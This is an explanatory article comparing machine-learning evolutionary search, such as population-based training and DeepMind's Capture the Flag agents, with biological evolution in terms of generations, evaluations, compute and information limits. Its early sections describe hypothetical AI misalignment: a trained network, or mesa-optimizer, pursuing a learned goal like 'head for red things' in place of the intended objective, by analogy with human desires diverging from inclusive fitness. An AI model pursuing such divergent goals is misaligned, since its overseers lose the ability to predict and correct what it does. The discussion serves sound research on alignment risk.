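# How the scale of evolutionary search in machine learning compares with biological evolution

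## Two nested loops and the question of scale

Evolutionary search methods keep a population of candidate solutions to a problem, score each one, copy the better ones with small changes, and repeat the cycle. In machine learning, the candidates are usually neural networks or recipes for training them. These methods are modeled on biological evolution, which has been running for more than three billion years and has produced every living species.

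The difference in scale between the two matters to a dispute among people who study the risks of AI. Humans want things that differ from what evolution selected them for. Some researchers expect AI training to produce a similar mismatch, while others argue that it is too unlike evolution for the human case to count as evidence. The dispute is partly about which machine process to compare with evolution and partly about how large that process is.

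### Selection, variation and inheritance

Evolution requires three things. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in some of those differences (inheritance), and some of the inherited differences must affect how many offspring a member leaves (selection). When all three conditions hold, the population changes over time without a plan.

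In a hypothetical population of human foragers, one person in a hundred carries a gene variant that helps digest starchy roots, and carriers raise on average 1% more children to adulthood than non-carriers. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation, and carriers reach half of the population after about 460 generations, or around 11,500 years at 25 years per generation. This model ignores genetic drift, which is random change in how common a variant is. While a variant is rare, it can disappear because a few carriers have no children, however useful it is.

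A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights using gradient descent. The training program measures how badly the network did on some examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have made the result slightly better, nudges every weight in the better direction, and repeats this a very large number of times. Gradient descent does not adjust some settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which fixes the size of the nudges. Good hyperparameter values are hard to guess in advance.

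Now suppose an engineer trains 100 networks side by side to play a video game, each with a slightly different learning rate. At the end of every day, a script ranks them by win rate, replaces the worst 20 with copies of the best 20, and changes each copy's learning rate by a random few per cent. This process has variation, inheritance and selection. If one network's initial learning rate is so good that it and its descendants always rank highest, its line grows to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 networks, then (since only 20 can double on any day) to 52, 72, 92 and 100. It holds more than half the places after six days. The same change took 460 generations in the foragers, mainly because having 1% more children is a far weaker advantage than leaving two copies when the lowest-ranked networks leave none.

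Fitness is the score that determines which individuals leave copies. The foragers' fitness is their reproductive success, which nobody chose, while the engineer chose win rate as the networks' fitness. Animal breeders also choose a score, but selecting for it can have results they don't expect. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI and evolution, one speaker points out that selecting the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop produces aggressive hens that make their neighbours less productive.

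### An outer loop around an inner one

The inner loop is the learning that happens within each forager or network. A forager learns over decades which plants are safe, how to speak and whom to trust, while a network adjusts its weights by gradient descent throughout each day. The outer loop is slower and selects among whole learners based only on how they turned out, measured by number of children for foragers and win rate for networks.

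Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) describes one cycle of biological evolution. A generation is born, its members learn throughout their lives, and what they learned is lost when they die. Differences in reproductive success then slightly shift the mix of traits in the species. Pope estimates that one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of this outer loop, assuming 20 years to a generation and two brain updates per second, a rate he considers conservative. Culture preserves a little of this learning, since children learn from their elders. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survives this way, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution does.

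The 100 networks avoid this problem because copying a network copies its weights, so the copy starts with everything its parent had learned. Other machine searches pass on only the recipe and train every offspring from scratch, which is closer to biology but takes more computation. Neuroscientists are also interested in the nested arrangement. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated how selection could build structure into networks that helps them learn afterwards, though the journal rated the evidence as incomplete.

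The inner loop also needs a signal to learn from. In animals, this includes hunger, pain and pleasure, and genes build the machinery that produces them. For networks, the signal normally comes from a formula that engineers write. In reinforcement learning, where the learner earns points for what it does, this formula is called a reward function. Engineers can also make the formula one of the inherited settings. For example, each of the 100 networks could have its own point values for picking up a coin or reaching a door. Over many rounds, the outer loop would tend to keep the point values that produce winners. Each network would then learn to maximise an evolved reward rather than its win rate.

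Human beings are the standard example of this divergence between the fitness that selected a learner and the goals the learner pursues. Selection in the human lineage acted on inclusive fitness, which counts the copies of a person's genes that reach later generations through relatives as well as through children. People mostly want other things: food, sex, status, and the company and welfare of those they love. For most of human history, pursuing those things led to descendants often enough. It no longer has to, because a couple who use contraception can have sex without conceiving, and a sweet drink satisfies a taste that once led people to ripe fruit. Few people care how common their own gene variants become, and some decide to have no children.

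### Two ways to map evolution onto AI

The human divergence says something about AI only if one can say what in AI corresponds to evolution, and there are two main candidates.

Most discussions of AI risk treat gradient descent as the counterpart of evolution. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual vocabulary for this comparison. It calls the training process the base optimizer. If the trained network itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective, the network is a mesa-optimizer, with *mesa* meant as the opposite of *meta*. In these terms, evolution was a base optimizer that produced human brains, which pursue objectives of their own.

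Their toy example shows how the gap could arise in a machine. An agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that had learned to head for red things would score as well as one that had learned to head for doors. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The red doors correspond to the foragers' environment, and the blue doors to a world with contraception. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with biology "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

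The rival mapping compares gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes (2021) argues for it in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can handle the whole range of human mental work). In his scheme, the human genome corresponds to the repository of code that trains an agent, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained agent. Evolution's only counterpart is then the engineers who write the code. But engineers automate part of that job when they have a program try many learning rates or network designs and keep the best. On this mapping, if anything in AI development repeats what evolution did, it is that automated search over training setups.

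| In biology | Training as evolution | Training as lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Search over training setups, by engineers or by an automated outer loop |
| Genome | The network's weights | Training code, hyperparameters, reward function |
| Learning during life | Whatever the finished network works out while in use | Gradient descent |
| Reproductive success | The loss or reward during training | The score that decides between training runs |

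Some people who build language models place their training between evolution and learning within a lifetime. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was at OpenAI in its early years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that animals have an outer loop of evolution and that AI developers are not running that process. He nonetheless called pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from the internet, a "crappy evolution", because it supplies the built-in knowledge and ability that animals get from their genes. Patel objected that the genome is far too small to list the strength of every connection in a brain, so evolution looks more like a search for a learning algorithm, which then learns the rest during life. Karpathy largely accepted the point about size. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company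 Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that language models, unlike brains, start from random weights, and so pre-training and reinforcement learning fall somewhere between human evolution and human learning.

### Why the choice of mapping makes scale matter

If training corresponds to evolution, the size of machine outer loops hardly matters to the argument about divergence. Every ordinary training run already stands in for evolution, even with a single network and no population, and the relevant figure to compare with the history of life would be the number of gradient steps. The argument would be about as strong without any outer-loop searches as with one that trained a million networks.

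If training corresponds to lifetime learning, an ordinary training run has no counterpart to evolution. Only a search over training setups could play that role, and not every such search would. A program that picks between two learning rates is formally an outer loop, but no one would expect it to produce a learner with desires its designers did not plan. To do that, a search would have to be large enough and vary things that affect what the learner ends up wanting.

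Byrnes illustrates the second requirement in a reply to a critic, arguing that outer loops are slow and so one should not expect much information from them. His example is a search by Co-Reyes and colleagues for new reinforcement learning algorithms, which varied the loss function, the formula that gradient descent minimises. He calculated that the formula it found contained at most 104 bits of information. People wrote the rest of the code, which he guessed was many thousands of lines. A search of this kind adjusts a design made by people, who can still read the result.

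Pope thinks the near-total mismatch between human values and inclusive fitness is what one should expect from a process that puts about a billion times more optimisation into the inner loop than the outer one and never corrects the inner loop while it runs. He suggests that anyone worried about having built such a system by accident look for a part that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the explicit outer optimiser. He doubts that AI developers would ever find such a lopsided arrangement worthwhile. Whether he and Byrnes are right about the mapping is a question for later, but both base part of their case on magnitudes that one can look up or estimate.

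### What to count

Six quantities describe the scale of an outer loop. The table gives them for the foragers and for the 100 networks, assuming the engineer runs the networks for 50 days.

| Quantity | Foragers | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People of breeding age at one time | 100 |
| Generations | Parent to child, about 25 years each | 50 daily rounds |
| Evaluations | One for each life | 5,000 |
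| Compute | The brain activity of everyone who lived | 5,000 network-days of training, plus the ranking games |
| Heritable material | The genome | Weights, learning rate, any reward settings |
| Sharpness of selection | 1% more children for carriers | Two copies for the best 20, none for the worst 20 |

An evaluation is one measurement of one candidate's fitness, and the evaluation budget is the total number of evaluations. The budget is usually the easiest figure to find for a machine search, but it should be reported with the compute used, because measuring one network may take a minute of play or a month of training. An evaluation also differs from a gradient step. It gives one number for a whole learner, without showing which inherited details were responsible, while a gradient step gives every weight its own correction. The optimistic speaker in *The Standard Analogy* relies on this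 contrast when she describes inclusive fitness as a sparse reward and says that AI developers can supply as much supervision as they like.

Counting generations also takes care. In the example, each round replaces only a fifth of the networks, so 50 rounds amount to about ten full replacements of the population. Many machine searches have no rounds and instead replace one candidate whenever a computer becomes free.

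Population size is the easiest quantity to misinterpret. The 100 networks are a head count, which the engineer could have doubled by renting more machines. A species' effective population of 10,000 is instead the size of an idealised population that would show as much random change in its gene frequencies as the real one does. The real head count is usually far higher. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these figures that evolution had a hundred times more candidates to choose from, and the true gap is probably larger.

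## Biological evolution in numbers

### The human lineage

Geneticists usually put the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages at six or seven million years ago. At 25 years per generation, the human lineage has had between 240,000 and 280,000 generations since then, or about 250,000. The date could be off by a million years or more, and generations may have been shorter at first, but neither is likely to change the count by more than a factor of two.

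The effective population size over most of that time was small, usually estimated at about 10,000. Geneticists can estimate it from the variation among living people because drift removes genetic variation faster from small populations. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) uses this figure for the breeding population of early *Homo sapiens*, and *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) uses it in calculations for the human genome.

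The human head count was larger than the effective population size. It is poorly known, but Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put it at under ten million before farming. One reason for the gap is that effective size depends far more on the generations when a population is small. Suppose a population numbers 100,000 for nine generations and crashes to 1,000 for one. Its average head count is about 90,000, but its effective size is the harmonic mean, about 9,200, because most of the loss of genetic variation happens in the crash. Effective size also falls when a few people have many children and others have none.

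If each life counts as one evaluation, the human lineage has had at most 2.5 trillion evaluations, assuming 10 million people in each of 250,000 generations. The real total was probably far lower. If the population averaged 100,000, it was 25 billion.

The human genome has about three billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each is one of four possible letters, so it can hold at most two bits of information (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), and the whole genome can hold at most six billion bits. Selection has left a detectable mark on only a small part of the genome. Hledík and colleagues put that part at under 15% and cite one estimate of 8.2%, or roughly 250 million letters.

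### When drift hides an advantage

In small populations, genetic drift can overwhelm selection when a variant's advantage is small. Population geneticists write this advantage as s. An s of 0.01 means that a person with one copy of the variant leaves 1% more children than a person with none.

People carry two copies of most genes, so a population of effective size N holds 2N copies. A new mutation starts in one of them. If the mutation does not affect survival or reproduction, each copy has the same chance, 1/(2N), of being the one from which all later copies descend. When N is 10,000, that chance is 1 in 20,000.

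When a variant has reached half the population and N is 10,000, chance alone typically moves its frequency by about 0.35 percentage points per generation, up or down. Selection raises it by at most s/4 per generation, which is 0.00025 points if s is 0.00001. Selection gains on drift over time because its effects add up, while random changes partly cancel. But after 2N generations, which is 20,000 here, drift has typically moved the frequency by about 40 points, while selection has contributed at most five. By then, chance may well have eliminated the variant or spread it to the whole population.

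When s equals 1/(2N), selection's contribution over the same period rises to about 25 points, comparable to drift's. That is why 1/(2N) marks the rough boundary. Well below it, the variant behaves almost as if it had no effect. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the exact chance that a single new copy eventually takes over the whole population. It is (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)), which gives these values for N = 10,000:

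| Advantage s | Extra surviving children per 10,000 carriers | Chance of taking over | Compared with a variant that has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0050% | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.0061% | 1.2 times |
| 0.00005, which is 1/(2N) | 1 | 0.012% | 2.3 times |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.20% | 40 times |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2.0% | 400 times |

A new mutation with the same 1% advantage as the foragers' starch gene dies out by chance 98 times in 100, nearly always in its first few generations. Slightly harmful variants also sometimes spread through the whole population by chance.

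Weak selection can still matter when it acts on many sites at once. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 sites in the genome, each of which had a helpful and an unhelpful version. The advantage at each site was below the threshold, so no single site was reliably in its helpful state. Selection added only 0.088 bits per site, which corresponds to about two thirds of sites having the helpful version instead of half. Random genomes have an average of 500 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of 16, so a genome with about 670 is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. Many human traits depend on large numbers of sites with tiny effects, and the threshold matters much less for those traits than for a single gene.

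### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in 1988 and kept them evolving in the laboratory for decades. He describes the routine in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017). Each day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium, where the supply of glucose limits growth. The cells multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 generations, and then stop growing until the next transfer. They cannot exchange genes, so mutation supplies all the variation.

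A flask holds roughly 500 million cells at the end of the day, and about five million of them go into the next flask. The effective population size is in the tens of millions, so the smallest advantage that selection can favor despite drift is more than a thousand times smaller than in humans. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic forced the laboratory to freeze it. The transfers have since resumed. The 73,500 generations are less than a third of the human count, but they involved over 60 trillion cell births, many times the upper limit for the human lineage.

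Lenski's group measures fitness by mixing evolved bacteria with their ancestors in equal numbers, growing them together for a day and counting the cells of each type. The ancestors are available because the laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them. The score therefore measures success in competition, though *The stagnation paradox* points out that people often misread it as a growth rate. The paper quotes an early report from the experiment, which found that evolved populations yielded *fewer* cells than the ancestor when each grew alone.

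*Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review of the field, notes that twenty years earlier a biologist might have predicted that the bacteria would reach their maximum fitness within a few thousand generations. All twelve populations were still adapting after 61,500. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* describes how Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Both curves flatten over time, but one approaches a ceiling while the other, a power law, rises without limit. The power law fitted much better, and it also predicted the later generations better when they fitted both curves to only the first 20,000.

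After about 31,000 generations, some cells in one population also began to feed on the citrate in the medium in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally cannot do. So a large population under steady selection does not quickly run out of improvements, even in an environment that never changes. However, the improvements all help the bacteria do well in that flask, where selection favours nothing much more complicated than eating the available food sooner than their neighbours.

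### Tame foxes

The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. His colleagues scored young foxes on how they reacted to people and bred from the least fearful and aggressive. Lyudmila Trut, who led the experiment after Belyaev's death, published its main figures in 1999. The experiment started with 30 males and 100 vixens. In each generation, no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females became parents. By the sixth generation, a few pups whined for attention and licked their handlers like dogs. The share of such pups rose to 18% by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70 to 80% after about thirty.

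This was fast for such a small population. With 30 males and 100 females, the effective size is at most about 92, because half of all genes come from the 30 males. At that size, drift would have outweighed any selective advantage much below half a per cent. Belyaev's selection was hundreds of times stronger than that threshold.

A standard rule in animal breeding shows why selecting foxes for tameness worked so quickly. The change in the offspring's average equals the parents' advantage over their generation's average multiplied by the share of the variation that is heritable. If fox tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females about 1.4, so the parents average roughly 1.7. Trut put the heritable share at about 35%, so the offspring should be about 0.6 standard deviations tamer than the previous generation.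 After ten generations at that rate, the average fox would be tamer than almost any fox in the starting population. Real progress is slower because selection uses up some of the variation. The calculation doesn't depend on new mutations, since breeding combines versions of genes that were already present in different foxes.

The main objection to the experiment is that farm breeding had already changed the founding foxes. *Being a Dog*, a review of dog domestication, traces them to Canadian farm stock that breeders had selected for docility over more than 50 generations. Lord and colleagues have argued that some of the famous changes in the foxes' appearance also predate 1959. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports them on skull shape. It found that wild foxes differed more from two groups of farm foxes, one bred for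 tameness and one not, than those two groups differed from each other. The samples were small, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

The objection undermines the popular story that a wild animal became a pet in ten generations and its skull changed as a by-product. It weakens the point about speed much less, because the farm foxes still varied in how they reacted to people, and a few rounds of strict selection on that variation changed the typical animal's disposition. Selection could not have changed a trait that did not vary among the founders until mutations produced some variation.

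### Limits on what selection can add

The foxes changed quickly through new combinations of genetic variants already present in the population. Biologists have argued since the 1950s about the separate question of how fast selection can build something new.

J. B. S. Haldane, a British geneticist, started the argument in 1957 with what he called the cost of selection. When a better variant replaces a worse one, carriers of the worse one must die early or leave fewer children. Haldane showed that the total number of these deaths does not depend on the strength of selection, because a stronger advantage causes more deaths per generation but for fewer generations. In the simplest case, where each individual has one copy of the gene, the total is the population size multiplied by the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the variant's starting frequency. If one individual in 1,024 has the variant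 at the start, the total is about 6.9 times the population size.

As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, Kimura showed that Haldane's cost is exactly the information gained when a variant spreads to the whole population. If one individual in 1,024 has the variant at first, its spread adds ten bits, or ten yes-or-no choices, because halving 1,024 ten times gives one. In 1961 Kimura concluded that a species can gain about one bit per generation, assuming that the population can double in that time and that deaths then return it to its original size.

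In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates the limit with a couple who have 16 children, of whom on average only two survive to reproduce. Selection has reduced 16 possibilities to two, which is three bits. Worden derived the same limit in 1995 and tried to show that it also holds for species that reproduce sexually. For a species with b offspring per couple, his limit is log₂(b/2) bits per generation, shared among all its traits. He counts only information that appears in the animal itself. For example, if half a species has blue eyes and half brown, and later all have blue, it has gained one bit. He admits that his mathematics was not rigorous, and he allows brief exceptions, such as a mole lineage that regains eyes by switching dormant genes back on.

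Worden's example of a new sense organ shows why the actual rate may be much lower than the limit. Suppose the organ requires 40 bits of design and gives a 20% advantage. The chance of getting all 40 bits at once is about one in a trillion, so the organ must evolve in steps. Suppose there are ten steps of four bits, each giving a 2% advantage. One animal in 16 has the right first step by luck, and its descendants need about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten steps take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the wait for useful mutations.

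The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. He modelled a genome as a string of G switches, each either good or bad, and defined fitness as the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If G is 100 million, a random genome has 50 million good switches, give or take 5,000, and killing the less fit half raises the average by about 4,000. Without sex, the survivors produce near-copies of themselves, so the differences among them soon run out and progress slows to about one bit per generation, the rate at which mutation can supply new differences. With sex, each child gets a random mixture of its parents' switches, so some children inherit combinations of good switches that neither parent had. This maintains plenty of variation for selection, and fitness rises by around √G per generation, on the order of 10,000 bits.

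Worden objects that fitness is nothing like a sum. A protein works only if its parts fold together, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes fails. He compares complex organs to a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This argument is good for new organs but weaker for traits that already vary. MacKay's model only requires the effects of small changes to add up roughly, as they often do for height in people or tameness in foxes. The two models disagree so much partly because they describe different parts of evolution.

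Hledík and colleagues offer the most general treatment. They compare the outcomes of evolution run many times from the same start, with and without selection, and measure the difference in bits. If selection always puts a particular DNA letter at a site that would otherwise be random, that site counts for two bits. They prove that the information gained per generation cannot exceed N × C, or 2N × C in sexual species where selection acts on both parents. N is the population size, and C measures how unequally the population reproduces. C is one bit if only the better half breeds, and close to zero if all individuals have nearly the same number of offspring.

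Their limit differs from Kimura's and Worden's by the factor N. If only the single carrier of a new variant can breed in a population of 100, the variant takes over at once. The gain is 6.6 bits and C is also 6.6, so selection gains one bit per unit of C. Most of that C comes from forcing the population along an improbable path. Weak selection only slightly changes the odds of the final outcome, so it can gain up to N bits per unit of C, though it gains very little at any one site. The earlier limits did not account for this because they assumed strong selection and no role for chance.

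The human limit is 600 bits per generation, given an effective population size of 10,000 and a C of 0.03. Hledík and colleagues doubt that our ancestors came close to it, because some selection was certainly strong and because changing conditions can reverse earlier gains.

| Limit | Rate | Over 250,000 generations | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | One replacement per 300 generations, his own estimate | About 800 replacements | Each replacement needs its own deaths; no drift |
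| Kimura | About 1 bit | 250,000 bits | Population can double each generation; no drift |
| Worden | 1 bit for 4 children per couple, 3 bits for 16 | 250,000 to 750,000 bits | Counts only visible traits; strong selection |
| MacKay, with sex | About 10,000 bits | All 100 million switches good | Effects of switches add up; half the population dies each generation |
| Hledík and colleagues | 600 bits | 150 million bits | Weak, steady selection at very many sites |

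The estimates in bits range from about 31 kilobytes to around 19 megabytes. Worden infers from the low end that the human brain contains very little design that other primates' brains lack, and is mainly a larger version of them. If so, the evolutionary step from apes to humans was small compared with the half-billion years of animal evolution before it.

The same formulas apply to deliberate selection. The fox breeders let one male in 20 and one female in five become parents, which gives a C of about 3.3 bits per generation, far above what natural selection can usually sustain in a slow-breeding mammal. Hledík and colleagues note that in genetic algorithms, the classic form of machine evolution, N is the number of fitness evaluations per generation. The limit rises in proportion to the number of evaluations, but selecting too harshly lowers the long-run gain because it destroys the variety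 that later generations need.

### The cost of running evolution again

If evolution produced human intelligence once, a large enough computer could in principle do it again, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated how large it would need to be. They put the world's insect population at 10¹⁹, assumed each insect has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and an electrically realistic one takes over a million. More detailed models add another three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and models that treat groups of neurons together save two or three.

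They concluded that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, though multiplying their inputs gives a low end nearer 10³⁴. Running for a year at the speeds they gave would take roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they thought that even another century of Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, would not close the gap.

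Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in 2020. She wanted to forecast when AI would become powerful enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and used several biological comparisons to guess how much computation that would take. The largest of them, the evolution anchor, covers everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, lay out her sum:

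- about 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly a billion years
- about 10²¹ animals alive at any time
- about 10⁴ operations per second for the average animal, which is roughly the output of a nematode, a tiny worm

Ajeya Cotra's evolutionary anchor, an estimate of the computation performed over the course of evolution, is 10⁴¹ operations. Nematodes dominate the total because there are so many of them. In a passage quoted in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022), Cotra estimates that the world's nematodes perform about 10²⁵ operations per second, slightly more than the total for seven billion humans. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵ operations instead. It puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 10²³ operations, which is 18 orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹.

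Cotra meant the anchor as a soft upper bound, reasoning that engineers should need no more computation than blind evolution did. Sempere objects that a simulation would also have to compute the world the animals lived in. How much this adds depends on how detailed that world must be. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates that include Sempere's own figure of under 10³⁰ operations for a modest environment, which would make no difference to the total, and about 10⁶⁰ for a simulation of the whole Earth down to its molecules. They spent around 20 hours trying to narrow the range, then gave up. Shulman and Bostrom expected a purpose-built environment to do better than a copy of nature because it could reward reasoning directly. That seems plausible, but no one has evolved general intelligence in any environment, so there is little evidence either way.

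Evolution's wastefulness lowers the estimate. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid a lot of this waste but cannot say how much computation that would save. They mention 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude as possibilities. With savings at the upper end, evolving intelligence would take little computation.

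Accounting for luck raises the estimate. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a vast number, evolution's computation on Earth understates what a new attempt would need. Ege Erdil, another critic of the anchor, thinks such effects could raise the estimate by as much as six orders of magnitude.

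Cotra's total has a further weakness for comparison with an outer loop in machine learning, because nearly all of it is inner-loop activity, the work that nervous systems did while animals were alive. Most of those animals were not our ancestors. Even if ten million people had been alive at every moment for six and a half million years, with brains performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, the human lineage would account for about 2 × 10³⁶ operations, or one part in 50,000 of the total. For the number of outer-loop evaluations, Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, most of them microbes without neurons.

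## Population-based training, including the Capture the Flag agents

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), by Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced population-based training as a more efficient way to choose hyperparameters. Researchers at the time usually used one of two methods. Random search trains many networks in parallel with different settings and keeps the best, so most of the computation goes to settings that turn out badly. Sequential search trains networks one after another and uses each result to choose the next settings, which can take many times as long as a single run. Population-based training takes about as long as one run because it searches for good settings while the networks are still learning.

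### How the method works

In one of their experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues trained 32 networks to translate English into German, each on its own graphics processor. Every network went through the same cycle:

1. The network takes 2,000 steps of gradient descent using its own hyperparameters.
2. It translates a set of test sentences, and a program calculates its BLEU score, which measures how closely the translations match human ones.
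3. The program picks another network at random and compares the two. If the other one is better by a statistically significant margin, its weights and hyperparameters overwrite those of the weaker network.
4. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2.
5. The network continues training from the copied weights.

Each network trained for 400,000 steps, which gives 200 rounds of selection and about 6,400 evaluations for the whole population. An experiment on image-generating networks had 45 members, each trained for 1,000,000 steps with selection every 5,000 steps, which gives 200 rounds and about 9,000 evaluations. In that experiment, any network in the bottom 20% copied one from the top 20%. This replaced about nine networks per round, or the equivalent of the whole population about 40 times over 200 rounds. The networks do not wait for each other, so the population has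 no generations in the strict sense.

Population-based training can use a fitness measure that gradient descent cannot optimise. The translation networks, for example, are selected by BLEU score, which is not differentiable, so they learn from a different objective that usually improves along with it. Jaderberg and colleagues require only that the two measures correlate.

"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" uses a toy problem to show that selection can make up for a gap between the fitness and what each learner optimises, which is a normal part of the method. The fitness is 1.2 minus the squares of two numbers, so the best answer is zero for both. Two learners start with both numbers at 0.9, and neither can see the fitness. One optimises a formula that counts only the first number, and the other optimises a formula that counts only the second. On its own, each learner brings one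 number to zero, leaves the other at 0.9 and stops at a fitness of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the better one's numbers every four steps and slightly perturbs the direction of its own updates, they reach the best answer.

### Sizes and gains

The populations had between 30 and 80 members in the main experiments, and the outer loop varied between one and four numbers.

| Task | Population | What evolved, besides the copied weights | Result without the method | Result with it |
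|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels of 3D mazes and similar tasks | 40 | Learning rate, reward for varied actions, how far back in time learning reaches | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 80 | Learning rate, reward for varied actions, weight of an internal bonus | 147% of human score | 181% |
| Six small StarCraft II tasks | 30 | Learning rate | 36% of human score | 39% |
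| English to German translation | 32 | Learning rate, three rates at which training randomly switches off parts of the network | 22.30 BLEU | 22.65 BLEU |
| Image generation | 45 | Learning rates of the two competing networks | 6.45 (Inception score) | 6.89 |

The baseline for the games is random search with the same number of workers and training steps, while translation and image generation use a carefully tuned schedule, which is harder to beat. The gain is large on Atari but modest on StarCraft II and translation.

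Population-based training did better with larger populations. With ten members, it was sometimes worse than random search, scoring 5,509 on Ms. Pac-Man against random search's 5,635. With 40 members it scored 8,124 against 6,177, and with 80 it scored 9,001 against 6,506. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that 20 to 40 members are enough for strong and consistent improvements and that adding more brings diminishing returns. Very small populations do poorly because the method is greedy. If every network copies an early leader, little variety remains to find anything better.

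Copying the weights and adjusting the hyperparameters both matter. On one maze level with 20 workers, random search scored 82, adjusting only the hyperparameters also scored 82, and copying only the weights scored 74, while doing both scored 96. The best hyperparameters also change during training. In the translation experiment, the population found a learning rate that started small, rose a thousandfold and then decayed, much like the schedule experts had worked out by hand.

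The researchers drew family trees for two of the experiments, and in both, every network at the end descended from a single one at the start. This has to happen eventually, because a founding line can die out but no new one can appear. As in Lenski's bacteria, each copy has only one parent, so improvements that arise in different lines cannot combine.

Population-based training also involves far fewer learning updates per evolutionary step than biological evolution does. A translation network takes 2,000 gradient steps per evaluation, while Pope estimates that the human brain makes over a billion updates per generation.

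### The Capture the Flag agents

The Atari experiment evolved the weight of an internal bonus, among other numbers, so the outer loop already had a little control over what the learners were rewarded for. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues gave the outer loop much more control in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), and published a later version in *Science* (2019).

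The Capture the Flag agents played in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team has a flag at its base, and a player scores by carrying the opponents' flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents played in teams of two on randomly generated maps. They received only the image on the screen and the points the game awards for events such as picking up a flag.

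Winning was the measure of fitness, but it was a poor reward to learn from, because an agent takes 4,500 actions in a game and the final result doesn't show which of them helped. An agent that played against copies of itself and learned only from wins and losses made no progress. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward made up of 13 game events, each with its own value. Eight events had positive values, such as capturing the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing a teammate return the flag. The other five had negative values, such as being tagged or seeing the opponents score. The initial values were random, with magnitudes between 0.1 and 10.

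The population had 30 agents, which played with and against each other. From time to time, the program compared two agents and estimated from their past games which would win. If the difference was large enough (the 2018 paper sets the threshold at 70%), the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, 13 reward values and eight training settings. Each of these 21 values then had a 5% chance of changing, nearly always by 20% up or down, so about one changed per copy. The agent then played at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

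Each agent played about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play. That allows at most 450 rounds of copying per agent. Counting each agent's games separately, the whole population played 13.5 million games.
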